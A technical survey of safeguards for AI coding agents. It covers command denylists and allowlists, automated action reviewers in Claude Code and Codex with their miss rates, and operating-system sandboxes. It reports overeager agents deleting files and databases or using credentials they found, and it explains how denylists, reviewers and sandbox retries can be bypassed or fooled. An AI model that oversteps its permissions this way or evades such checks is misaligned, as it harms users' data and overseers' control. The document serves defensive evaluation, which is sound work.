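If an allowlist omits a harmless command, the developer gets an unnecessary prompt and can add a rule. If a denylist omits a dangerous command, the harness doesn't block it, and the developer may not notice the omission until the command has done damage.

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode from public projects on GitHub. For each list, they identified which of seven file operations, including reading, writing and deleting, the rules blocked in at least one form. A language model then proposed other commands that might perform each blocked operation. A test program ran each proposed command in a sandbox on marked files to check that it worked.

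Among denylists that blocked an operation in one form, 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation, missed at least one other command with the same effect. The model probably missed some equivalent commands, so the true figures could be higher. But Chen and Lin inferred each list's purpose from its rules. A developer who blocked one common deletion command may only have wanted to stop the agent's usual way of deleting files, and the list could be adequate for that.

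To block reading a file completely on a standard Debian Linux system, a denylist that already covered some of the commands needed another 217 on average. Blocking deletion took another 54. Most of the missing commands were not secret tricks, and commands whose short public summary mentioned the operation were much more likely to be gaps than others (40.1% compared with 5.7%). The denylists tended to miss less popular programs, and Chen and Lin also found more gaps among programs that can do several jobs. Blocking such a program would also stop its harmless uses, so a longer list can't solve the whole problem.

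In a cautious mode, a command that a denylist misses still triggers a prompt before it runs, provided it matches no other rule. Chen and Lin discount that protection because users approve most prompts, but the study with planted dangerous commands is better evidence for their pessimism than the approval rate.

Denylists are most fragile when developers combine them with a broad allowlist. Li tested this combination on the same 968 attack commands, and six of the eight agents allowed more of them than under the read-only policy. Qwen Code allowed 87%, up from 43%, and OpenCode allowed 36%, up from 9%. Adding deny rules to a nearly unlimited allowlist is therefore a poor substitute for narrowing it.

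### ShellPlan

Li's proposed repair, ShellPlan, removes the second parse. It translates a command once into a structured plan that lists each program, its arguments and any files the command redirects to. It accepts only part of the Bash language. If a command uses anything else, ShellPlan holds it for approval.

ShellPlan then checks the arguments against specifications that list the options and the number of file names each program may receive. For example, a program that can write its result to a named file may receive an input file but no output file. This is an allowlist for arguments, so an option the specification doesn't mention also needs approval. The specifications matter as much as the single parse. An earlier version without them still allowed 32 of the 55 cases in which a permitted program had harmful options.

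If the plan passes, ShellPlan has the kernel start each program directly, without a shell. It repeats the checks after filling in variables and wildcards, because these can change the arguments. It leaves any operating-system sandbox in place, so an approval can't switch the sandbox off. Li proves that ShellPlan runs only the plan it has checked. Li also proves a limit on which files the programs can write, assuming that the programs behave as specified and that no attacker has tampered with the system outside the workspace.

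In the tests, ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack cases. Li also compared it with other checks in a benchmark where ten models attempted attack tasks and harmless tasks, with no one available to approve anything.

| Check | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Typical checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2 milliseconds |
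| A language model as reviewer | 6 | 87 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1 millisecond |

The drop from 93 to 74 completed harmless tasks is substantial, but it depends heavily on the model and the task. On standard development tasks, the six most capable models completed all 36 with ShellPlan, the same as without a check. Most of the loss came from four smaller models, which often failed to find another way to write a rejected command. Also, 40 of the 100 harmless runs used tasks that deliberately called for shell features ShellPlan doesn't support.

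ShellPlan did less well on recordings of real agent sessions. It admitted 75% of the read-only steps in 48 sessions from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In 12 sessions with the OpenHands agent it admitted none, because every command began by changing the working directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Support for this may be easy to add, but until then an OpenHands user would have to approve every command or change how the agent writes commands.

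The security results also need independent confirmation, since Li designed both the defense and the tests. Li's reviews of two earlier versions found a total of 14 security flaws, and the final version still had one known gap in how it protected git's internal files. The 0 of 4,174 result still has some value, but attackers who adapt to ShellPlan may find cases that the tests missed.

Even a perfect command check would not make `npm test` safe. ShellPlan can confirm that the command starts npm with the expected arguments, but npm then runs the project's code, so Li excludes the command from the proof that file writes are limited. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tests a related design that evaluates a structured description of an action instead of shell text. Jing acknowledges that this design can't detect effects outside the file system.

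### Using allow rules with a sandbox

Allow rules work best against accidents. An agent that makes a mistake usually writes the command in its ordinary form, which is the form Anthropic says its deny and ask rules cover. With a short allowlist, routine commands run immediately and unfamiliar ones stop for approval. This gives a developer who would otherwise turn off every prompt most of the same convenience.

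An attacker can write a command that fits the allowlist's rules, so the allowlist needs to be backed by a limit that doesn't depend on the command's wording. In Li's tests, Codex's workspace sandbox blocked every write outside the workspace across the 968 attack commands that its checker had trouble judging. The sandbox still let commands change ordinary files inside the workspace, as intended.

The developer also has to check whether an allowed command still runs in the sandbox. In Codex it runs outside, so developers should reserve allow rules for commands that need to, such as one that only displays a GitHub pull request. Codex has a command for testing which rules apply to a given command line, and a rule file can include examples that should and shouldn't match. These tests can catch a rule that is broader than its author meant, but not a harmful option of a program that the author meant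 to allow.

If the web shop's developer uses Claude Code with the sandbox on, a rule allowing exactly `npm test` removes a frequent prompt, while the sandbox limits what the project's code can do. The developer should keep the prompt for `git push`, because restricting access to local files can't undo a change on the server.

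## Automated reviewers that approve actions in place of the user

Rules that match a command's text can't distinguish a push the developer asked for from one that leaks private code, because the two commands may be identical. An automated reviewer can treat them differently because it compares the proposed action with the user's request. The two best-documented examples are Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, and Codex's Auto-review, which OpenAI released a month later. Auto mode reviews most shell commands, while Auto-review reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox.

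### How auto mode decides

Anthropic documents a fixed order of checks for each tool call, and its March post explains the two stages of the review itself:

1. The harness applies the user's stored rules. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule triggers a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the call run without review. Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow rules.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the working directory, run without review, apart from edits to a list of protected files. Version control lets the developer check and reverse ordinary edits later.
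3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, a model that answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model examines the same material again and reasons before it decides.
5. If the second look also ends in a block, the harness refuses the call and gives the agent a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke. The agent also gets an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.
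6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. It resumes once the user approves an action.

A headless run has no user to take over at step 6. In March, the harness ended the run at that point. Anthropic has since changed the harness so that it still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. A nightly job can now continue after a few false alarms, but an overeager agent can also keep trying. If the reviewer returns no verdict, for example because the server fails, the harness blocks the action.

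The reviewer's policy is a set of rules in ordinary language. By default, a user's request can't override the rule against sending private data out. It can override softer rules, such as the one against a force-push (an upload that overwrites history on the server), but Anthropic requires the user to name the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A user can also add a restriction by writing "don't push" in the chat. The reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so this restriction is lost if the harness drops the message when shortening a long conversation, whereas a deny rule would still apply.

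In the web-shop task, the edit needs no review. The test run does, unless the developer has stored a rule for `npm test`. The `classifyAllShell` setting sends shell commands to the reviewer even if a rule is stored. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the March rules, which make an exception for installing packages the project already lists, but not for one the agent picks itself. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether fixing a test includes adding the new date library.

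The reviewer's defaults can change, as they did for pushes. In March, they blocked direct pushes to the main branch. Anthropic now allows pushes to any branch of the working repository except those whose names suggest a release, though the reviewer still checks for secrets and similar problems. A team that relied on the March rule now needs an ask rule or branch protection on the server.

### What the reviewer can read

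Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It removes the results because planted instructions usually enter the conversation through them. If a file contains an instruction to send secrets to a web address, the reviewer receives only the agent's attempt to send them, which nothing in the user's request explains.

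Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. The reviewer performed worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions when the inputs included the prose and the results. When it saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The restriction hides useful evidence from the reviewer. If the agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since had the harness supply some facts itself, so the agent can't slant them. For instance, the harness runs `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work and tells the reviewer whether there is any such work.

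The agent still reads every tool result, including any planted instructions. A separate program scans each result first and adds a warning if it appears to contain an injection. The agent can follow planted instructions despite the warning, so the reviewer must still check the resulting action.

### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

In Codex, the sandbox sets the default limits, and an automated reviewer answers escalation requests in place of the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation page. The reviewer evaluates commands that need to run outside the sandbox, blocked network connections, edits outside the writable directories and some calls to outside tools.

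In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 actions that would have stopped for a person went to an automated reviewer instead. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The user therefore got three questions instead of 720. These figures don't show whether any of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

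Codex's reviewer gets more evidence than Claude Code's. It sees the agent's visible messages and the tool results, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. It could confirm, for example, that a job number came from a search. But instructions planted in tool results and the agent's justifications can also reach this reviewer. Anthropic's experiments support showing the reviewer less, but they used Anthropic's own model and a small set of cases, so they don't show which design is better for Codex.

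Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry. The reviewer takes that approval into account but may deny the action again.

### Error rates from the vendors' own tests

A reviewer can block harmless actions (false positives) or let dangerous ones through (false negatives, or misses). The table combines figures from Anthropic's March post and OpenAI's April post. OpenAI reports recall, the share of dangerous cases caught, but the table shows the share missed.

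| Reviewer | Test cases | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| Auto mode | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to send out data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Not given | 9.7% missed (90.3% recall) |
| Auto-review | Synthetic injections: remote code, stolen secrets, uploads | Not given | 0.7% missed (99.3% recall) |
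| Auto-review | All injection categories, including deletion and tampering | Not given | 9.8% missed (90.2% recall) |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from actions that agents really attempted. That is about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it isn't a random sample. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which an automated reviewer may also find harder to recognize.

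Much of the 17% miss rate comes from the second look. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. In 300 harmless calls, that would be about 25 false alarms, compared with about one for the full system. The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push.

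OpenAI's lower figure, 9.7% against Anthropic's 17%, doesn't show that its reviewer is better. OpenAI constructed its cases, while Anthropic collected its own from real sessions, and the companies may differ on which actions count as overeager. The reviewers also receive different commands, because Codex's sandbox has already dealt with many that Claude Code sends for review. Even if the cases were equivalent, the difference could be due to chance, because 9.7% lies inside Anthropic's confidence interval.

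The 99.3% recall covers only three kinds of injection, and it drops to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues write that the additional misses were mostly cases the reviewer rated as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, the 90.2% partly measures disagreement about severity.

False alarm rates are also hard to compare. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real escalation requests that users had approved, but some of the 0.9% it denied may have been requests that users shouldn't have approved.

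### Independent tests with harder cases

*Overeager Coding Agents* points out that vendors' self-tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first outside evaluation of auto mode, used 128 requests for server and deployment work, written to leave the user's authorization unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many risky changes never reached the reviewer because the agent made them by editing project files.

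Ji and colleagues chose requests that invite overreach, so their 81% is consistent with Anthropic's 17%. But vague requests are common, and the result shows that the exemption for project edits is poorly suited to projects whose files control live servers.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a different weakness, which allowlists share: a reviewer that sees only the request and the command can't tell what the command's code will do. In 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run one of the project's own tools, whose code also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task is paired with a version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. Such a reviewer sees the same information in both versions, so it can only allow both or block both. In one task, the user asks for `make migrate`, which should update a database's structure. Auto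 mode allowed the command, which also removed three tables.

With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues then replaced its reviewer with their own system, Caper, which first runs the command in a container without network access. Caper takes a snapshot, records which files the command changes and which connections it attempts, and gives a short report to a model. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and restores the snapshot otherwise. Harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless counterparts to these tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. On SABER, a benchmark of 682 more varied tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

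Wu and colleagues used the same agent and reviewer models for both systems, neither from Anthropic. This makes the comparison fair, but the 62.7% doesn't show how auto mode performs with its normal models. The first benchmark also suits Caper because it contains only cases of hidden harm and matching controls. The gain is still large enough to suggest that evidence of a command's effects helps more than further instructions to the reviewer. A report like Caper's would have shown the developer's 48,218 deletions before they became permanent, provided the live project was in the container.

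Caper can undo only local changes, so it has to block or simulate the network during the first run. An attacker could also write a tool that detects the container or postpones its damage, and the tests did not cover such attacks.

### The evidence for making auto mode the default

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results it used to justify making auto mode the default. They came from the study with planted dangerous commands, two outside evaluations that Anthropic had arranged, and an analysis of its users' sessions.

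Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and the rules for handling data. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

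The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets, which include the attacks Anthropic had studied. If the unseen attacks also started at 12%, their new rate would be about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the remaining 88%). So the improvement carried over to new attacks, but Anthropic doesn't report how many there were. A fixed set also doesn't show what would happen if attackers kept adapting to the improved reviewer.

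In the second evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against auto mode. The Codex results are more useful for judging the value of the controls, because more attacks succeeded there. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded under full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of more than two-thirds. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox, which full access also switches off.

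The evaluation is weaker as a comparison of the two products. Anthropic commissioned it, and both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards of the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex version tested was already out of date. According to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026), Codex also received safer Auto-review defaults on 5 August for models with strong hacking skills.

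Anthropic's third analysis used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions.

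These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the monitoring flags. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions overall, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because it also flags blocked attempts, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

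Users also choose the mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each tool call himself. If many developers do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm. Auto mode may still have caused part of the gap, but this analysis can't show how much.

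### From research preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, although some were asked whether to switch. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise and API customers at first so that administrators could review the change. When Soldani checked on 12 November, it was the default on those plans too. In late October, Anthropic had also announced it as the default for Pro, Max and Team users in most of its other Claude apps.

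In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise bypass all checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. Making it the default broadened the intended audience to include developers who read their permission prompts. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that such developers are rare, which the study of testers supports.

In Codex, a user or company still has to turn Auto-review on. OpenAI (2026) uses it for its own staff, but keeps Codex in the sandbox and requires someone to approve connections to unfamiliar destinations.

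### The dispute over model-based checks

When auto mode came out, Willison wrote that he was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection, because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on files and network connections. He also noted that auto mode let the agent install packages a project already lists. If the list doesn't pin the version, an attacker who takes over a package can deliver malicious code through a routine-looking install.

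Determinism alone doesn't make a control safe. The command checkers Li tested were deterministic, and many failed. Willison's stronger point is that a sandbox's limit covers every command, however an attacker words it. A reviewer's miss rate is only an average over test cases, and an attacker will look for cases the tests didn't include.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got Claude Code to run malicious code in auto mode, and he claimed it worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). The trials were small, so the 80% figure is rough. The attack wasn't among Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios, so it doesn't contradict their result, but it shows how little a perfect score on a fixed set guarantees. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* notes that each step of the attack was reasonable by itself, which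 is a problem for a reviewer that judges actions one at a time.

By the same account, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort reviewer, and that isolation and network limits are the real boundary. Anthropic's documentation also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI's says that Auto-review should complement good sandbox design, not replace it. The vendors defend their reviewers by arguing that users would otherwise approve prompts without reading them or switch the checks off. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts.

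The vendors also argue, with good reason, that a sandbox isn't enough on its own, because it doesn't account for an action's purpose and developers have to open it up for each new service the work requires. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer trades determinism for expressivity, meaning it can account for intent and circumstances.

Experience at companies that use auto mode supports combining the two kinds of control, but it is weaker evidence of how well the reviewer works. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, keep deny rules for the most dangerous commands, and that Gusto limits the agent's access to outside tools separately. False alarms alone could explain Gusto's finding that about 10% of sessions included a block, which Vorwerck cites as evidence that auto mode is useful. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls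 has about a 10% chance of at least one block, since 1 − 0.996^26 ≈ 0.10.

Both sides therefore recommend a sandbox for firm limits, but they still disagree about the default. Codex's auto-review normally works behind a sandbox, so a wrong approval lets one action cross the boundary. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, and without it every command that auto mode approves runs with the developer's full rights. Willison's objection therefore applies more strongly to Claude Code's default than to Codex. If users turn on Claude Code's sandbox alongside auto mode, the agent has to name the servers a command needs. If the reviewer approves, the harness opens the network to those servers for that command only.

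## Operating-system sandboxes on the developer's machine

Codex and Claude Code can sandbox commands directly on the developer's computer. The commands use the real project and the tools already installed there, but the kernel blocks file or network access outside the limits the harness sets. Containers and microVMs also isolate commands, but *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a Linux sandbox for agents, notes that they require extra set-up and that their start-up time becomes noticeable when an agent runs many short commands.

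### One command, from launch to refusal

For Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, the task was to train a model to work in a shell, which required a safe way to run its commands. Their Linux launcher needs neither Docker nor administrator rights, and it is small enough to follow in full:

1. A text filter rejects commands that match known patterns for recursive deletion or for processes that copy themselves endlessly.
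2. The launcher starts a new process in its own network namespace. A namespace gives a process a separate version of some part of the system, and this one has no connection to the outside.
3. The process sets a flag that prevents it from gaining new privileges, for example by starting a program that normally runs with administrator rights.
4. The process gives the kernel a list of Landlock rules. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process restrict its own file access. These rules let it read files and run programs in a fixed set of system directories. In one working directory, it can also write, create and delete files.
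5. Only then does the process start Bash with the model's command.
6. The original process collects the output, and stops everything the command started if a time limit expires. The limit was ten seconds in the experiments.

Because the limits are in place before Bash starts, every process that the command launches inherits them. If *P* is the command's process together with all its descendants, *W* the working directory and *S* the system directories, the sandbox guarantees that

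writes(*P*) ⊆ *W*, reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *S*, and network(*P*) = ∅.

The text filter in step 1 has the weaknesses of any denylist. Su and Wen include it because the kernel rules permit deletion inside *W*, but a gap in the filter doesn't endanger files outside *W*.

Suppose the web shop's test runner tries to write a log to a folder in the developer's home directory. The kernel returns an error, the test runner prints it, and the harness passes the output to the model. The agent could change the tests to write the log inside the workspace, or it could make an escalation request. In Claude Code, it makes the request by retrying the command with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter, which sends the command through the normal permission checks. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows the user which extra privileges the agent requests and the reason it gives.

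When tests need to write to one more folder, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* recommends adding that folder to the list of writable paths. This leaves the other limits in place, whereas running the whole command outside the sandbox removes them all.

Models don't always identify the sandbox as the cause of a failure. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's agent often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access. Cursor then changed the output to name the restriction responsible and sometimes recommend an escalation request. Haugland reports that agents recovered far better and that scores on Cursor's internal tests improved significantly, but gives no figures.

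### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS has a built-in sandbox, Seatbelt. The harness starts a command through a program named `sandbox-exec` and supplies a profile, a set of rules that allow or deny kinds of system call and access to particular files and directories. The profile applies to the command and everything it starts. Cursor generates its profile at runtime from the workspace's settings, the administrator's settings and `.cursorignore`, a file in which the developer lists what the agent should not access.

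Cursor considered three alternatives. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program the agent might run, so a program the agent wrote or altered could have inherited Cursor's trusted status. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, which means Apple discourages new uses and may eventually remove it. A sudden removal is unlikely because Chrome still depends on Seatbelt, but Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Zed would all need a new macOS sandbox if Apple did remove it.

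### Namespaces, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

Linux has no single equivalent of Seatbelt, so each product combines several kernel features.

**Bubblewrap** is a launcher that uses namespaces to give a command its own view of the computer. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex uses it to let a command read the whole disk but write only to permitted directories. The command has no outside network connection, and its separate process list hides the developer's other programs.

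**Landlock** leaves a process's view of the disk unchanged but restricts what the process may do with particular files and directories. It can also restrict which network ports the process may use.

**Seccomp** filters system calls. The kernel runs a small filter program on each call and can reject the kinds the sandbox doesn't permit. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments but can't easily read a file's path, so it can't distinguish a write to the workspace from a write to the home directory. Products that use seccomp therefore need another mechanism to restrict file access.

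On Linux, Cursor combines Landlock with seccomp. It hides the files listed in `.cursorignore` by covering them with copies that sandboxed commands can't read or change. Haugland says finding those files is the slowest part of starting the sandbox.

*Sandlock* uses the same two features for fixed rules and sends decisions that depend on circumstances to a supervisor process. It criticizes launchers such as bubblewrap because they can't restrict traffic by server name. Claude Code, which uses bubblewrap, adds a network proxy outside the sandbox to do this.

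Older descriptions of Codex's Linux sandbox may be wrong about current versions. In *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, Willison (2025) found that the sandbox used Landlock and seccomp. By July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues found that it used bubblewrap, with Landlock only as a fallback.

### Restricted tokens and firewall rules on Windows

Windows has no ready-made sandbox that suits a coding agent, according to Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. When he joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or turn on full access. He examined three existing features:

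- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need to access. A coding agent may need any tool the developer has installed.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop. Codex has to work on the developer's actual project with the developer's tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include this feature.
- Integrity levels prevent less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. Lowering the workspace's level would have let every low-trust process on the computer write there, not just Codex.

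Wiesen's team built its own sandbox instead. Each Windows process has a token that records its identity, and each file has an access list of the identities that may use it. Codex creates an artificial identity and adds it to the workspace's access list. It then starts each command with a write-restricted token, so Windows allows a write only if the account running the command and at least one identity on a short list in the token both have permission. That list contains the artificial identity, the login session and the group Everyone.

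In the first version, which ran commands under the developer's own account, a write to the developer's documents folder would normally pass the first check and fail the second. A write to a folder that the Everyone group can write to could pass both.

Blocking the network was harder. The first version set environment variables that directed tools such as Git to a dead address, but a program could ignore the variables and connect anyway. Windows Firewall offered a stronger block, but its rules couldn't target the artificial identity, and a rule for the developer's account would also have blocked the developer's other programs. Codex now runs offline commands under a separate local account, and a firewall rule blocks all of that account's outgoing connections. Commands that are allowed to use the network run under a second account without that rule.

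Setting up this design requires administrator rights to create the accounts and firewall rules. OpenAI still offers the version without firewall rules as a weaker fallback.

### Which products sandbox commands

The table compares four products, based on their vendors' accounts from 2026 and on Barbaste and colleagues' reading of the Codex source code.

| Product | When the sandbox is on | macOS | Linux | Windows |
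|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | By default | Seatbelt | Bubblewrap | Restricted tokens, access lists and firewall rules |
| Claude Code | When the user or an administrator enables it | Seatbelt | Bubblewrap | Only inside WSL2 |
| Cursor | Depends on the user's run settings | Seatbelt | Landlock and seccomp | Linux sandbox inside WSL2 |
| Zed | By default | Seatbelt | Bubblewrap | Only through WSL |

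Anthropic states that Claude Code runs commands on Windows without a sandbox when it is outside WSL2, a Windows feature that runs a Linux system. The developer who lost 48,218 files was working on a Windows project, so a local sandbox would have required running Claude Code inside WSL2.

Claude Code users turn the sandbox on with the `/sandbox` command. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A company that relies on the sandbox should set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true`, which makes the failure to start an error instead.

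Cursor introduced its sandbox as an alternative to more detailed allowlists. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* announced that commands would run automatically without network access, and that users could still choose to approve every action. Haugland reported that by February 2026, a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox.

Many agents have no operating-system sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues identify a sandbox in only three of the eleven harnesses they examined, counting Claude Code's optional one. Those without one include Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Nous Research's Hermes and Pi, though Pi's users can add Anthropic's sandbox as an extension. Among the simplest harnesses, Aider can ask for confirmation, and Mini-SWE-Agent mainly limits the number of steps and the cost.

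Hermes and OpenCode lack native sandboxes even though they are among the largest harnesses in the study, so small project size doesn't fully explain the omission. Hermes has a 3,200-line module for approving commands, and a native sandbox also takes several thousand lines of code. Hermes instead lets users choose to run commands in separate environments, such as containers, which can isolate the commands. On the developer's own machine, it relies on command patterns, a form of denylist.

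A setting named "sandbox" may mean different things in different products. In OpenCode's source code, for instance, the word refers to separate working copies of a Git project, which don't restrict what a process can do. The security company NCC Group says the interaction between sandbox modes and permission settings also makes it harder to understand what an agent is allowed to do.

### What Claude Code leaves outside

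Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Soldani and Anthropic list several parts of a session that remain outside it:

- **Built-in tools for files and the web.** These run inside the Claude Code process, and permission rules restrict them instead.
- **Programs that extend the harness.** These include local MCP servers, mods and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session). They have the developer's full rights.
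- **Exempted commands.** The user can list commands that always run outside the sandbox. Approved retries also run outside it, as do most commands that the user types into Claude Code's own command prompt.

Suppose the web shop's developer installs a local tool server that queries the live database. The sandbox can stop a shell command from reaching the database, but the tool server runs outside the sandbox and can still connect. The developer would have to restrict the server separately, for example by giving it a read-only database account.

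As in Codex, an allow rule can also weaken the sandbox. If the agent retries a command outside the sandbox and the rule matches that command, the retry runs without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` disables these retries, but commands on the user's exemption list still run outside the sandbox.

Anthropic advises running the entire Claude Code process inside its sandbox software or a container to put tools, hooks and MCP servers behind one boundary. *Airlock* (2026) describes Nvidia's OpenShell, which also wraps the whole agent. A small program starts the agent and uses Landlock to limit its file access. Seccomp intercepts each attempt to use the network, and a supervisor outside the sandbox checks the attempt against the policy and opens any permitted connection itself. Wrapping the whole agent leaves fewer gaps than wrapping only shell commands, but the boundary has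 to allow everything the harness needs, including a connection to the model.

### Why default read access matters

By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer, and Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read everything except certain denied directories. Development tools need broad read access because they use libraries, settings and other files scattered across the disk. On Windows, OpenAI had to give Codex's separate accounts permission to read the developer's profile folder, because Windows normally keeps users out of one another's profiles.

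Broad read access also exposes keys in the home directory. Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing* warns that under Claude Code's default policy, sandboxed commands can read the files that usually hold SSH and AWS keys, and inherit any tokens in environment variables. This local default doesn't follow Anthropic's principle, quoted by Willison (2026), that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated".

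Blocking the network for shell commands reduces the danger but does not remove it. A command's output goes back to the model, so a secret that the command prints leaves the machine in the next request to the model provider. The agent can also pass the secret to its other tools, some of which can reach the network from outside the sandbox. An overeager agent may use a key it has found to get past an obstacle, as happened at PocketOS.

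Claude Code users can deny reads of the home directory but allow reads of the project. Anthropic's example uses `denyRead` with `~/` and `allowRead` with `.`. These rules belong in the project's settings file, because in the user's personal settings `.` refers to Claude Code's settings folder, and the rules would block reads of the project.

A limit this strict may break tools that keep their settings in the home directory. A developer can instead block specific files that contain keys and remove secret environment variables before each sandboxed command. Soldani notes that a deny rule still applies inside an allowed directory, so the developer can leave the home directory readable but block every `.env` file in it, since these files commonly hold secrets. This approach is less disruptive but protects only the secrets the developer remembers to list.

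Su and Wen's launcher uses the opposite default, allowing reads only in the working directory and selected system directories. This restriction is easier to apply in a training environment, where the researchers choose the tasks and tools.

### How many prompts a sandbox removes

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Most of the reduction presumably comes from a setting, now on by default, that lets most sandboxed commands run without approval. The setting applies even in cautious permission modes, so a shell command may change a project file without a prompt when the same change made with the built-in editing tool would require approval.

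Cursor reports a smaller gain. Its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones, which would leave 30 interruptions out of 50.

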